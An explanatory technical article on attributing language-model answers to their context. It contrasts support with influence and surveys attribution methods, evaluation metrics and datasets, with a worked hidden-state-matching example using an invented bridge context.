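# Attributing language model answers to their context when the answer is paraphrased or reasoned

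## What does it mean to attribute an answer to its context?

Context attribution is the task of tracing a language model's answer back to the parts of the input it is based on. Many applications give the model documents along with the user's question, such as search results, a contract or a set of research papers. These documents are the *context*. When a model condenses sixty pages into three sentences, a reader who wants to check the answer needs to know where in those pages to look. A developer who wants to fix a wrong answer needs to know which passage produced it. These two needs call for different kinds of link between the answer and the context.

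An attribution method first divides the context into units that can receive credit. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls these units *sources*. A source may be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word, depending on how finely the user wants to trace the answer. An *attribution* connects part of the answer to one or more sources, either by a link or by a set of scores.

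### A four-sentence example

Suppose that a user supplies the following invented context and treats each sentence as one source.

- S1: The Alder Bridge was designed by Ines Varga.
- S2: Varga was born in Lorn.
- S3: Lorn lies on the northern coast.
- S4: The bridge opened in 1931 after four years of construction.

A model might draw on it in any of these ways:

| Answer | Relation to the context | Sources that support it |
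|---|---|---|
| "The Alder Bridge was designed by Ines Varga." | copies S1 word for word | S1 |
| "Ines Varga drew up the plans for the Alder Bridge." | paraphrases S1 | S1 |
| "After four years of construction, the bridge opened in 1931." | reorders S4 | S4 |
| "The designer of the Alder Bridge came from the northern coast." | combines three facts | S1, S2 and S3 together |

The copied answer is a *verbatim span*, so a plain text search would find its origin. The paraphrase keeps the names but changes the verb, while the reordered answer uses the same words as S4 in a different order. The last answer responds to a *multi-hop question*, which requires facts from two or more sources. A reader has to go from the Alder Bridge to Varga, from Varga to Lorn, and from Lorn to the coast. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) calls an item that joins two facts in this way a bridge entity. Neither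 of the bridge entities here, Varga and Lorn, appears in the answer. S2 shares no words with the answer, but the reasoning requires it.

Researchers sort question answering by how much of the answer is copied from the context. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) defines extractive question answering as the case where the model takes the words of its answer directly from the context. In abstractive question answering, the words need not appear in the context. Semi-extractive answers mix copied spans with connecting text written by the model. Attribution methods that do well on extractive answers often fail on the other two kinds. *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models* (Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier methods fail because they search for a matching passage, while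 an answer that combines information does not state the intermediate facts that such a search would need.

### Support and influence

A source *supports* a statement if a reader could verify the statement from it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked human annotators whether an ordinary listener would affirm the statement with the words "According to cited webpages" put in front of it. When a statement had several citations, they also asked whether the pages together supported it. For example, two pages might jointly support the claim that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with each page covering one benefit. The northern-coast answer also needs this joint test, since none of its three sources would support it alone.

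Support comes in grades of difficulty. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, list three common standards:

- exact match, where the words of the answer appear in the source;
- valid paraphrase, where the answer rewrites content of the source without changing the conditions under which it is true;
- textual entailment, where the answer follows logically from the source.

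The copied bridge answer meets the first standard, and the paraphrased and reordered answers meet the second. The multi-hop answer meets only the third, and only if S1, S2 and S3 count as one source. Even then, the logic is approximate, as it usually is in ordinary language. "Came from" is a reasonable paraphrase of "was born in", but someone born in Lorn might have left as a small child.

Whichever standard applies, support is a relation between two pieces of text that does not depend on the model. Worledge and colleagues point out that the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model had produced it.

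A source *influences* an answer if removing or changing it would change what the model generates. Worledge and colleagues called such links contributive and links of support corroborative, but they were considering training data, so they compared the model with a second one trained without the document in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the context, where the test takes far less compute because the same model can be run again with a sentence deleted from the input and the results compared.

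Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turned this comparison into an explicit rule. They remove a piece of supplied information that points to a known answer, then sample four new answers from the model. The piece counts as influential if the model gave the indicated answer with the piece present and gives it at most once in the four runs without it. The piece counts as non-influential if the model gives that answer in three or four of those runs, or if it did not give it with the piece present. If the answer appears in two of the four runs, they leave the case unscored.

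A source can support an answer without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model can answer "Berlin" from its training alone and then cite a supplied document that contains the fact. The citation is correct, but the model would still have answered "Berlin" without the document, so the document did not produce the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, which means citing a source that the model did not use to reach its answer.

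A sentence in the context can influence an answer without supporting it if the model misinterprets what it was given. Suppose a model is asked about the Alder Bridge and answers, "Construction began in 1931". S4 is the only sentence that contains the year, so removing it would very probably change the answer. But S4 does not support the claim, because the bridge opened in 1931 after four years of construction, which puts the start around 1927. A search for support should find nothing here, but a search for influence leads to S4, where someone correcting the error should look. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite misinterpreted facts as a reason to study influence separately.

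Even within a single answer, the passages that support it can also differ from those that influenced it. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) gave a small model ten retrieved passages and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model's citations matched the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. But when the researchers removed the passages one at a time, one of the cited passages had only a weak effect, while seven uncited passages shifted the output. These effects may be minor, because the score counts changes in the answer's wording and in its list of citations, so a reworded "yes" registers as influence. The researchers also normally set the threshold at the median score for each question, which makes about half of the passages influential by design. They reported this result only as a worked example and switched off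 the removal step for their full run of 7,405 questions. Still, the example illustrates that citations can match the marked evidence without showing how the uncited passages affected the answer.

The removal test can also miss a passage's effect inside the model. Zhou and colleagues state that their measure captures dependence and not internal reliance, so a passage that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as non-influential, whatever the model did with it internally. In the Berlin case, the document may well have affected the computation without changing the answer. The invented bridge mostly avoids this problem because no model can have learned Varga's birthplace in training.

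### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

An attribution is *correct* if its sources support the statement and *faithful* if its sources influenced the model's answer. Either property can hold without the other. Wallat and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, requiring the document both to support the statement and to have had a causal effect on it. Crediting S4 for the wrong construction date is therefore faithful but incorrect under the first definition, and unfaithful under theirs.

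A second meaning of "faithfulness" causes more confusion. Much of the literature uses the word to mean that an answer agrees with its context. Wallat and colleagues note that other researchers use "answer faithfulness" for the extent to which a cited document supports a statement, which is correctness. Basu and colleagues use "context faithfulness" for a model's tendency to answer from the supplied text rather than from what it learned in training. To study this, they altered the text, for instance to say that Seattle's Space Needle is in New York. A context-faithful model asked where the Space Needle is then answers "New York".

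Neither property guarantees a faithful attribution. A model can answer "New York" from the altered sentence but cite a different one. If the model ignores the context and answers "Seattle" from training, a faithful attribution would cite no source. A high "faithfulness" score in a paper may therefore describe either the answer or the attribution, and the reader has to check which.

### What a method can measure inside the model

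A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of *layers*. At each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token in light of the text before it. The word "bridge" therefore has different hidden states in S1 and S4.

Researchers usually compare two hidden states by *cosine similarity*, which measures the angle between the vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors $u$ and $v$,

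$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Within each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens. When a head processes a token, it assigns an *attention weight* to that token and to each earlier one, and it lets through more information from tokens with larger weights. Each layer has many heads, and different heads do different work. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows one head that puts high weights on the numbers the answer needs, and two others in the same model that put high weights on seemingly unrelated text.

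After the last layer the model assigns a *next-token probability* to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For an answer $R$ with tokens $r_1,\dots,r_n$, a context $C$ and a question $Q$,

$$p(R\mid C,Q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(r_i\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

This probability allows a finer test of influence than comparing finished answers. A researcher can hold the answer "Ines Varga" fixed, delete S1 and see how far its probability falls. The probability can fall noticeably even when the model would still give the same answer.

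### Four families of method

Most attribution methods work from one of these measurements, or ask a model outright:

- Matching representations: the method compares the hidden states of the answer's tokens with those of the context's tokens and credits the most similar passage. Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, do this with cosine similarity, for verbatim spans only.
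- Reading attention: the method credits the sources that receive high attention weights while the model generates the answer. Basu and colleagues rely on a single well-chosen head, whereas Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry learn how much to trust each one.
- Removing context: the method deletes or masks sources, an operation known as *ablation*, and measures the change in the answer's probability. ContextCite belongs here.
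- Generating citations: a model writes the citations itself, either together with the answer or in a separate step afterwards. Balasubramaniam and colleagues train models for the separate step.

Only removing text from the context directly measures its influence on the answer. Similar hidden states show that the model represents two stretches of text in similar ways, which is a clue to where a copied span came from but proves neither support nor influence. Attention weights are closer to the mechanism that produces the answer, but simply averaging them over all heads gives unreliable attributions, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry note. Generated citations are usually meant to show support, because developers train and score them against evidence that a reader could check.

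### The datasets that recur

A handful of datasets supply most of the test questions:

- QuoteSum, from Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *SEMQA*, has 4,009 human-written answers to 1,376 questions, with every copied span marked and labelled with its source.
- Verifiability, from Liu and colleagues, has human judgements of whether the citations of four commercial search engines supported their sentences in early 2023; Phukan and colleagues derived a token-level version, Verifiability-Granular.
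- HotpotQA, from Yang and colleagues, has about 113,000 questions, most of which combine or compare facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, with the supporting sentences marked.
- MuSiQue, from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, has about 25,000 questions that chain two to four single-step questions together.
- QASPER, from Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing, with answers and evidence supplied by specialists.

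The human labels in all five record where an answer's words came from or which text supports it, but not what a given model used. On multi-hop questions, the text that supports an answer and the text a model used can differ widely. Trivedi and colleagues discuss a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. The first intended step is to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut. But the context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip that step and still be right. The annotators' evidence covers both steps, while a model that took the shortcut used only the evidence for the second. To block such shortcuts in MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues hid the answer to the first step and discarded question pairs where a trained model could still answer the second.

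The Alder Bridge context would fail that check. It mentions one coast and one person, so a model asked which coast the designer came from could answer "the northern coast" from S3 alone. The correct attribution would still be S1, S2 and S3, but the faithful attribution might be only S3. Adding a second designer, born in a town on the southern coast, would force the model to follow the chain.

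## How is an attribution judged?

Researchers judge attributions in three ways. They compare the returned sources with evidence that people have marked, check whether the sources entail the statement, or remove the sources and measure how much the answer changes. The first two methods test whether the sources support the statement, while the third tests whether they influenced the answer, so the same attribution can pass one test and fail another.

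### Agreement with marked evidence

Datasets such as HotpotQA and QASPER record which passages annotators considered necessary for each answer. If $E$ is the set of marked sources and $A$ is the set that a method returns, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap E|}{|A|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap E|}{|E|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

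Precision is the share of returned sources that the annotators marked, and recall is the share of marked sources that the method returned. F1 combines the two and stays low if either is low.

The answer "The designer of the Alder Bridge came from the northern coast" needs S1, S2 and S3. A method that returns only S3 has a precision of 1, because S3 belongs to the evidence, and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. A method that returns all four sentences in the context has a precision of 3/4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.86, even though it doesn't help the reader find the evidence. This score is high because the context is so short. If the same three sentences were in a context of forty, returning everything would give an F1 of about 0.14. F1 scores from contexts of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

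Many papers instead report *top-1 accuracy*, the share of cases where the highest-scoring source is one that the annotators marked. S3 alone gets full marks on this measure, although it isn't enough to verify the answer. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, ranked the ten paragraphs that accompany each HotpotQA question and checked whether the top one was marked. Counting shared words put a marked paragraph first 96% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. The short answers often reuse names from the question. Finding either of the two necessary paragraphs is enough, so even a near-perfect score doesn't show whether a method can find the other one.

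The size of the sources also affects measured accuracy. In a context of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, a random guess finds the one relevant paragraph one time in ten and the one relevant sentence one time in fifty. With larger sources, an attribution can also be counted as correct when it is only close. Suppose the Alder Bridge text is one of the ten paragraphs, and a method traces "Ines Varga drew up the plans for the Alder Bridge" to S4, the sentence about the opening date. The method has found the right paragraph but the wrong sentence. Every correct sentence lies in a correct paragraph, so paragraph-level accuracy can never be lower than sentence-level accuracy for the same output.

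Exact spans are even harder to find, because the boundaries have to match. If annotators marked "designed by Ines Varga" and the method returns "Ines Varga", its word-level precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAQuer* that earlier researchers had tested hidden-state matching only on paragraph-level citations, so it was unclear how well it would find exact spans.

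The annotations can be incomplete. If another sentence states the designer's name but the annotators marked only S1, a method that returns the other sentence loses points for a correct attribution.

### Entailment: AIS and AutoAIS

New answers have no annotated evidence, but researchers can ask people whether the source supports the statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) defines the standard protocol, *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS). Annotators first check that they can understand the statement in its setting. For example, they can understand "It opened in 1931" only if they know which bridge "it" refers to. They then decide whether the source fully supports the statement. The AIS score is the share of statements that pass.

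AIS has no penalty for irrelevant text, so a method can score well by citing too much. Hirsch and colleagues checked individual facts from summaries of several documents. When they cited the source documents whole, 91.5% of the facts passed their human check, but the cited text averaged about 1,700 content words. When they prompted a language model to pick out the supporting spans, the average fell to 32 words, but only 39% of the facts passed. An AIS score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the cited text.

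Human judgement is slow, so most papers use an automatic version called AutoAIS. It relies on a *natural language inference* (NLI) model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The model gives a yes or no for each statement, and the AutoAIS score is the share of yes verdicts.

*Attributed Question Answering* (2022) found a correlation of 0.96 between the AutoAIS and human scores of different systems. For individual questions the correlation was much lower and varied from system to system, so AutoAIS was better at ranking systems than at checking a particular citation. Systems that used AutoAIS to choose their sources also did worse with human judges than their AutoAIS scores predicted. Choosing sources by an imperfect score favours those that the score overrates. *RARR* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.74 between AutoAIS and human judgements, and AutoAIS's errors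 leaned towards accepting unsupported sentences.

Automatic metrics can even rank systems in the wrong order. Hirsch and colleagues also tested long answers to questions, comparing whole-document citations with the short passages that a method called Attribute First had selected before writing each sentence. AutoAIS scored the short passages higher, by 84% to 71%, but the human check scored the whole documents higher, by 91% to 54%. The human sample had only 20 examples for each method, with standard errors of 5 to 9 percentage points, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be noise. One likely cause is that the whole documents contained about 4,600 content words, far more than NLI models usually handle well.

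### How well do automatic judges agree with people?

Ding and colleagues ran the widest recent comparison, testing eight automatic scorers on answers that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. They report AUROC, the probability that a supported example scores higher than an unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows three of the scorers: a general NLI model; BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are; and MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents.

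| Dataset | General NLI model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The NLI model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA. The same model did best on HAGRID, where the answers are about as long but the cited evidence is much shorter, so long answers alone do not explain the LFQA result. Ding and colleagues could not isolate the cause.

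They also tried choosing the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on a fourth. On average, its AUROC was 0.17 below that of the best scorer for the fourth dataset. Using MiniCheck on every dataset reduced the gap to 0.04. They recommend checking a scorer against human labels from the dataset it will be used on.

NLI scores can agree weakly with human ratings on specialised text. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared an NLI score with human ratings of 51 summaries of clinical trials and found a correlation of only 0.30. Agreement was weakest for the rating of unsupported claims, which are the most important errors for a test of support to catch.

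Many developers now prompt a large language model to judge attributions. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets, and its performance did not drop sharply on LFQA. It cost about a hundred times as much as the automatic scorers and gave no usable score for 15% of the items.

Agreement between two model judges is poor evidence that either is right. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 examples and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The two models reached 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people. A majority vote among models would keep any errors they share. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) makes the related objection that a vote still has no human-labelled reference to correct it.

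*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight language models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations. One test claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The textbook is relevant but contradicts the claim, so a judge has to assess relevance and support separately. The reference labels for relevance and support came from a council of six language models, so a high score shows agreement with other models, which may differ from agreement with people.

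Where researchers did compare language-model judges with people, the results depended on the task:

- In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), the judge and human researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a single citation supported it. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim as fully supported and the researchers did not. Leaving out one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised the two figures to 75% and 81%.
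- In *AuthTrace* (2026), one annotator agreed with 91.2% of a judge's verdicts on evidence recall and 88.4% of its verdicts on evidence precision. The annotator only marked "agree" or "disagree" on verdicts that the judge had already given, which probably raised the agreement.

Lenient judges make citations look better than they are. A system that gets a 90% support score from a language model could score well below that with careful readers, and measuring the gap requires labeling a sample by hand.

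### Ablation: measuring influence

Ablation tests use the model itself as the reference. The simplest measure is the *top-k drop*, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues define for an answer $R$, context $C$ and question $Q$ as

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}=\log p(R\mid C,Q)-\log p(R\mid C_{-k},Q),$$

where $C_{-k}$ is the context without the $k$ sources that the method scored highest.

Suppose that a model asked for the bridge designer's surname gives "Varga" a probability of 0.8. An attribution method ranks S1 first. Without S1 the probability falls to 0.2, since the model can still guess the name from S2. The top-1 drop is

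$$\ln 0.8-\ln 0.2=\ln 4\approx 1.39\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Only the ratio matters, so a fall from 0.004 to 0.001 gives the same result. If another method had ranked S4 first and removing S4 left the probability at 0.8, its drop would be 0. To test one sentence of a longer answer, researchers keep the earlier sentences fixed, so influence that passes through those sentences does not count.

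The top-k drop depends only on which sources score highest. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests all the scores together. The researcher removes many random sets of sources, one set at a time, and records the answer's probability after each removal. For each set, the attribution's prediction is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. It is 1 if the predictions put the ablations in the right order, and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

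For example, suppose that a method scores S1, S2, S3 and S4 at 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0 for the northern-coast answer.

| Sources kept | Predicted effect | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| S1 and S3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| S2 and S3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| S1 and S4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Both columns fall from top to bottom, so the LDS for these three ablations is 1. If the first two probabilities changed places, the LDS would drop to 0.5. A real test uses many more ablations.

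A *deletion curve* plots the answer's probability as sources are removed one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. A good attribution makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under it is better. The test comes from image classification, where the paper *RISE* (2018) used it to evaluate an attribution method also called RISE. Researchers now also use "RISE" for the area under the curve. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) adapted the test to language models by overwriting prompt sentences with the token that normally marks the end of a text.

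Suppose the probability is rescaled to be 1 with the full context and 0 with no context, and that deleting S3, S1, S2 and S4 in that order takes it to 0.25, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area under the curve is about 0.21. If a method puts the irrelevant S4 first and keeps the others in order, the curve stays at 1 for an extra step and the area rises to 0.46. An *insertion curve* adds sources back to an empty context, so a larger area is better.

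RISE uses only the order of the scores. A variant called Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also checks their size, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) explains. In the example, deleting S3 removes three quarters of the probability. A method that gives S3 75% of the total credit matches this drop. Another method might give S3 only 30% but still rank it first. The two methods get the same RISE score if they rank everything else the same way, but the second gets a worse MAS score because of its 0.45 mismatch at the first step.

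### How ablation tests can mislead

Removing text can produce input unlike anything the model normally reads, and the answer may then change because the input is strange. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altered film-review sentences became unnatural, counting a sentence as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the originals. For an instruction-tuned version of the small model Gemma-2b, erasing the words an attribution method picked made 20% to 81% of the sentences unnatural, depending on the method. Replacing those words with a mask or "unknown" token made 93% to almost 100% unnatural, and having a second model rewrite them into fluent text made 1% to 11% unnatural. Deleting a whole sentence from a document usually leaves grammatical text, so the problem is probably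 smaller there, though a later "she" or "the bridge" may lose its referent.

Changing how the text is altered can even reverse the verdict. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of words that an attribution method scored highest, altered the rest, and compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, words chosen by attention in Llama 3.2 beat the random selections 86% of the time when the researchers deleted the remaining words, but only 43% of the time, worse than chance, when they replaced those words with words from other examples. Across 28 comparisons of attention, changing the procedure moved only five across the 55% threshold that the researchers took as evidence of faithfulness.

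Random selections are a useful control because removing almost any text can lower an answer's probability. In 18 of 56 English tests with deletion, the attribution did worse than random words, which the drop in probability alone would not have shown. Attributions in long documents also need a random baseline, but the exact rates may not carry over because most of these experiments used small models to classify short texts.

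A small drop is also ambiguous, because the method may have picked the wrong source or the model may not have needed one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that removing sentences had a limited effect for every method tested, because models can produce plausible text from memory. Deleting one of two sentences that state the same fact may also change nothing.

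Ablation tests also favour methods that use ablation. *Leave-one-out* attribution deletes each source in turn and scores it by the drop, so no method can beat it on the top-1 drop. ContextCite learns a score for each source so that the sum predicts the effects of random deletions, which is almost exactly what the LDS measures. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also train their attention-based method on random deletions. These results are still meaningful if influence means the effect of removal. But the ablation methods have an advantage in these tests over hidden-state matching, which nobody trained to predict that effect. A fairer comparison would also alter the text in a way that none of the methods used in training.

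### When the tests disagree

If a model answers the northern-coast question from S3 alone, an attribution to S3 has a recall of 1/3 and fails AIS, yet its top-1 drop may be large. An attribution to S1, S2 and S3 has a perfect F1 and passes AIS, although deleting S1 or S2 might change nothing. The results differ because F1 compares the attribution with the marked evidence and AIS checks whether it supports the answer, while the top-1 drop measures how much the model relied on it. They can also differ when a model answers from memory, since it may not have needed the marked evidence.

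Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested whether models answer from memory by altering the key information in a context so that it no longer supported the answer. The correct response was then "I don't know", but Llama 3.3 70B still answered 37% of the multi-hop questions. Many of these answers were presumably wrong, but across the 39 models tested, some matched the original answer. With the original context in place, those matching answers would have looked well supported, and agreement with the annotators would not have shown that the model could give them without the evidence.

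Basu and Chakraborty tested, for three models, whether attributions that overlapped more with words people had marked also did better under ablation. The correlations were all smaller than 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, the test would have detected a strong link but could have missed a weak one. Models' own citations can also fail an influence test. In *Did the Model Use That?*, an untrained model credited a passage in 98% of the cases where the passage influenced the answer and in 65% of the cases where it did not.

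| Test | Bears on | What it measures | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, recall and F1 | Support | Overlap with the evidence that annotators marked | The annotators may have missed valid evidence, and large sources make the task easier |
| AIS | Support | Whether people find that the source fully supports the statement | Citing far too much text carries no penalty |
| AutoAIS and language-model judges | Support, indirectly | Whether a model finds that the source supports the statement | Accuracy varies between datasets, and judges can be too lenient |
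| Top-k drop | Influence | Fall in the answer's probability without the top sources | The altered input may be unnatural, and redundant sources can hide each other's effect |
| Linear datamodeling score | Influence | How well the scores predict the effects of random removals | It favours methods trained on random removals |
| Deletion curves (RISE, MAS) | Influence | How early the probability falls as sources disappear | The result can depend on what replaces the deleted text |

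## How does hidden-state matching find the source of a copied span?

Hidden-state matching traces a copied span to the part of the context whose hidden states are most similar to the span's. Phukan and colleagues developed it after noticing that models often answer from documents by copying phrases and joining them with "glue text" of their own. They reasoned that such a model must have some internal record of where each phrase came from, probably in its hidden states. The method needs no training or separate search system, but someone has to choose which layer's hidden states to use.

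### The method step by step

The first step is to join the document, the question and the answer, in that order, and run the combined text through the model once. This gives every token a hidden state $h^l$ at each layer $l$. Because the document comes first, its hidden states are the same whatever the question. The answer comes last, so its hidden states can reflect both the document and the question.

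Next, the method decides which parts of the answer are copied. It marks an answer token $a_i$ as copied if at least one document token $d_j$ is similar enough,

$$\max_j\,\cos\!\left(h^l_{a_i},\,h^l_{d_j}\right)>\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. Tokens that fall short count as glue text and get no source.

To trace a copied span $S$ of $n$ tokens, the method averages their hidden states:

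$$h_S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h^l_{a_i}.$$

It compares $h_S$ with every document token and keeps the most similar few, which Phukan and colleagues call *anchor tokens*. Around each anchor it tries windows of neighbouring tokens up to a maximum length. It averages the hidden states in each window $W$ to get $h_W$, and returns the window that best matches the span:

$$W^*=\arg\max_W\,\cos(h_S,h_W).$$

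If the context is already divided into passages, each passage gets the score of its best window and the highest-scoring passage is the attribution.

Anchors reduce the number of windows the method has to score. A document of 8,000 tokens has about 120,000 windows of up to 15 tokens, but with 15 anchors, the method has to score at most 1,800 of them.

### A small worked case

Suppose a user asks who designed the Alder Bridge and the model answers "Varga". The name appears in both S1 ("The Alder Bridge was designed by Ines Varga") and S2 ("Varga was born in Lorn"), so a text search finds both sentences but doesn't identify which one is the source.

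Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Say the model splits the name into two tokens, "Var" and "ga", with hidden states (1.2, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.8, 1.2, −0.1) in the answer. Their average is (1, 1, 0). The window around the name in S1 averages (0.9, 1.1, 0.1), and the window around it in S2 averages (1, 0.2, 1). The cosines are

$$\cos(h_S,h_{S1})=\frac{0.9+1.1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2.03}}\approx 0.99,\qquad \cos(h_S,h_{S2})=\frac{1+0.2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2.04}}\approx 0.59.$$

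The method picks S1. The name is spelled the same in both places, so the difference must come from the surrounding text. In S1 and in the answer, the name follows words about who designed the bridge.

### The 2024 results

Phukan and colleagues tested the two halves of the method separately. All four models they report reached an F1 of 0.96 at detecting copied tokens in QuoteSum, compared with 0.90 for a prompted GPT-4. Some of that gap comes from different conventions about where a copied span begins, because GPT-4 tended to leave out opening words such as "The".

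The F1 scores on Verifiability-Granular are weak evidence that hidden-state matching can identify copied tokens. All three models tested scored 0.84, ahead of GPT-4's 0.79, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.99. But Phukan and colleagues point out that the threshold with the best F1 marks practically every token as copied. If about 73% of the tokens were copied, marking every token as copied would also give an F1 of 0.84. They therefore compared precision and recall across a range of thresholds, and concluded that the method was about as good as GPT-4.

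For finding the source of a span that annotators had already marked, they measured how often the top-scoring passage was the right one.

| Method | QuoteSum | Verifiability-Granular |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state matching, three models of 6–7 billion parameters | 87.5–90.0% | 77.3–77.7% |
| Hidden-state matching, OPT-350m | 75.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4, prompted | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| MonoT5, a trained ranking model | 89.2% | 67.4% |
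| BM25, which scores shared keywords | 75.7% | 68.2% |
| People | not tested | 92.0% |

QuoteSum is the easier dataset, with 3.4 passages per question on average, so a random guess is right about three times in ten. Verifiability-Granular has about 69 candidates per question, mostly single sentences, so a random guess is almost always wrong. Phukan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did badly on it because models are worse at locating information in long inputs. That result is for a 2024 model and doesn't show how well current models would do.

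The Verifiability-Granular test set has only 197 annotated statements, so each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points. The lead over GPT-4 is too large to be chance, but the differences between the three models are too small to distinguish from it. The test set also leaves out some of the hardest cases, answers that combine evidence from several sentences, because Phukan and colleagues kept only statements that annotators had linked to a single source sentence.

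### What each layer contributes

A high score on copied text could come from matching the words or their context. Comparing layers helps to separate the two. In the larger models, the hidden state at layer 0, before any processing, depends only on the token. At that layer "Varga" has the same vector in the answer, in S1 and in S2, so both cosines in the worked case would be 1 and the method would have to break the tie arbitrarily.

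On QuoteSum, layer 0 was nevertheless the most accurate layer in all the larger models. Phukan and colleagues excluded it when choosing the best layer because it favours exact word matches, so the figures in the table come from later layers. Most QuoteSum spans evidently occur in only one place, so the words alone identify the source. An accuracy near 90% is therefore little evidence that the hidden states contain information about where a phrase came from. In OPT-350m, accuracy instead started low and improved towards the middle and final layers. This model's layer 0 also encodes each token's position, so the same word has a different hidden state at each position.

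A phrase that occurs in several sources provides a better test. Phukan and colleagues collected such cases from QuoteSum and compared each layer with a random choice among the places where the phrase occurred. Early layers did worse than the random choice and later layers did better, with the best results in the middle layers for Llama-70b and Mistral-7b and in later layers for Llama-7b and OPT-350m. This is the best evidence that the method uses context as well as wording. The early layers' poor results are less striking because the random baseline was given the places where the phrase occurred, while the method had to find them.

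The last layers also have a weakness. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) argues that training pushes the final hidden state to predict the next token rather than to capture the meaning of the text so far. Two passages about different bridges that both lead up to "was designed by" could therefore have similar final hidden states. No single layer suits every model, so a user needs some labelled examples to choose one.

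Cosine similarity can also mislead. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) explains that hidden states tend to point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated tokens can have a high cosine. If every vector in the worked case also contained a shared component of (3, 3, 3), the cosine would be almost exactly 1.00 with S1 and 0.98 with S2. S1 would still score higher, but the gap would shrink from 0.40 to 0.02, and both would now pass a threshold of 0.9. *From Associations to Activations* subtracts the average vector before comparing to correct for this. Phukan and colleagues instead chose a separate threshold for each layer and model, and found that early layers needed higher thresholds.

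### Spans early in the answer are harder

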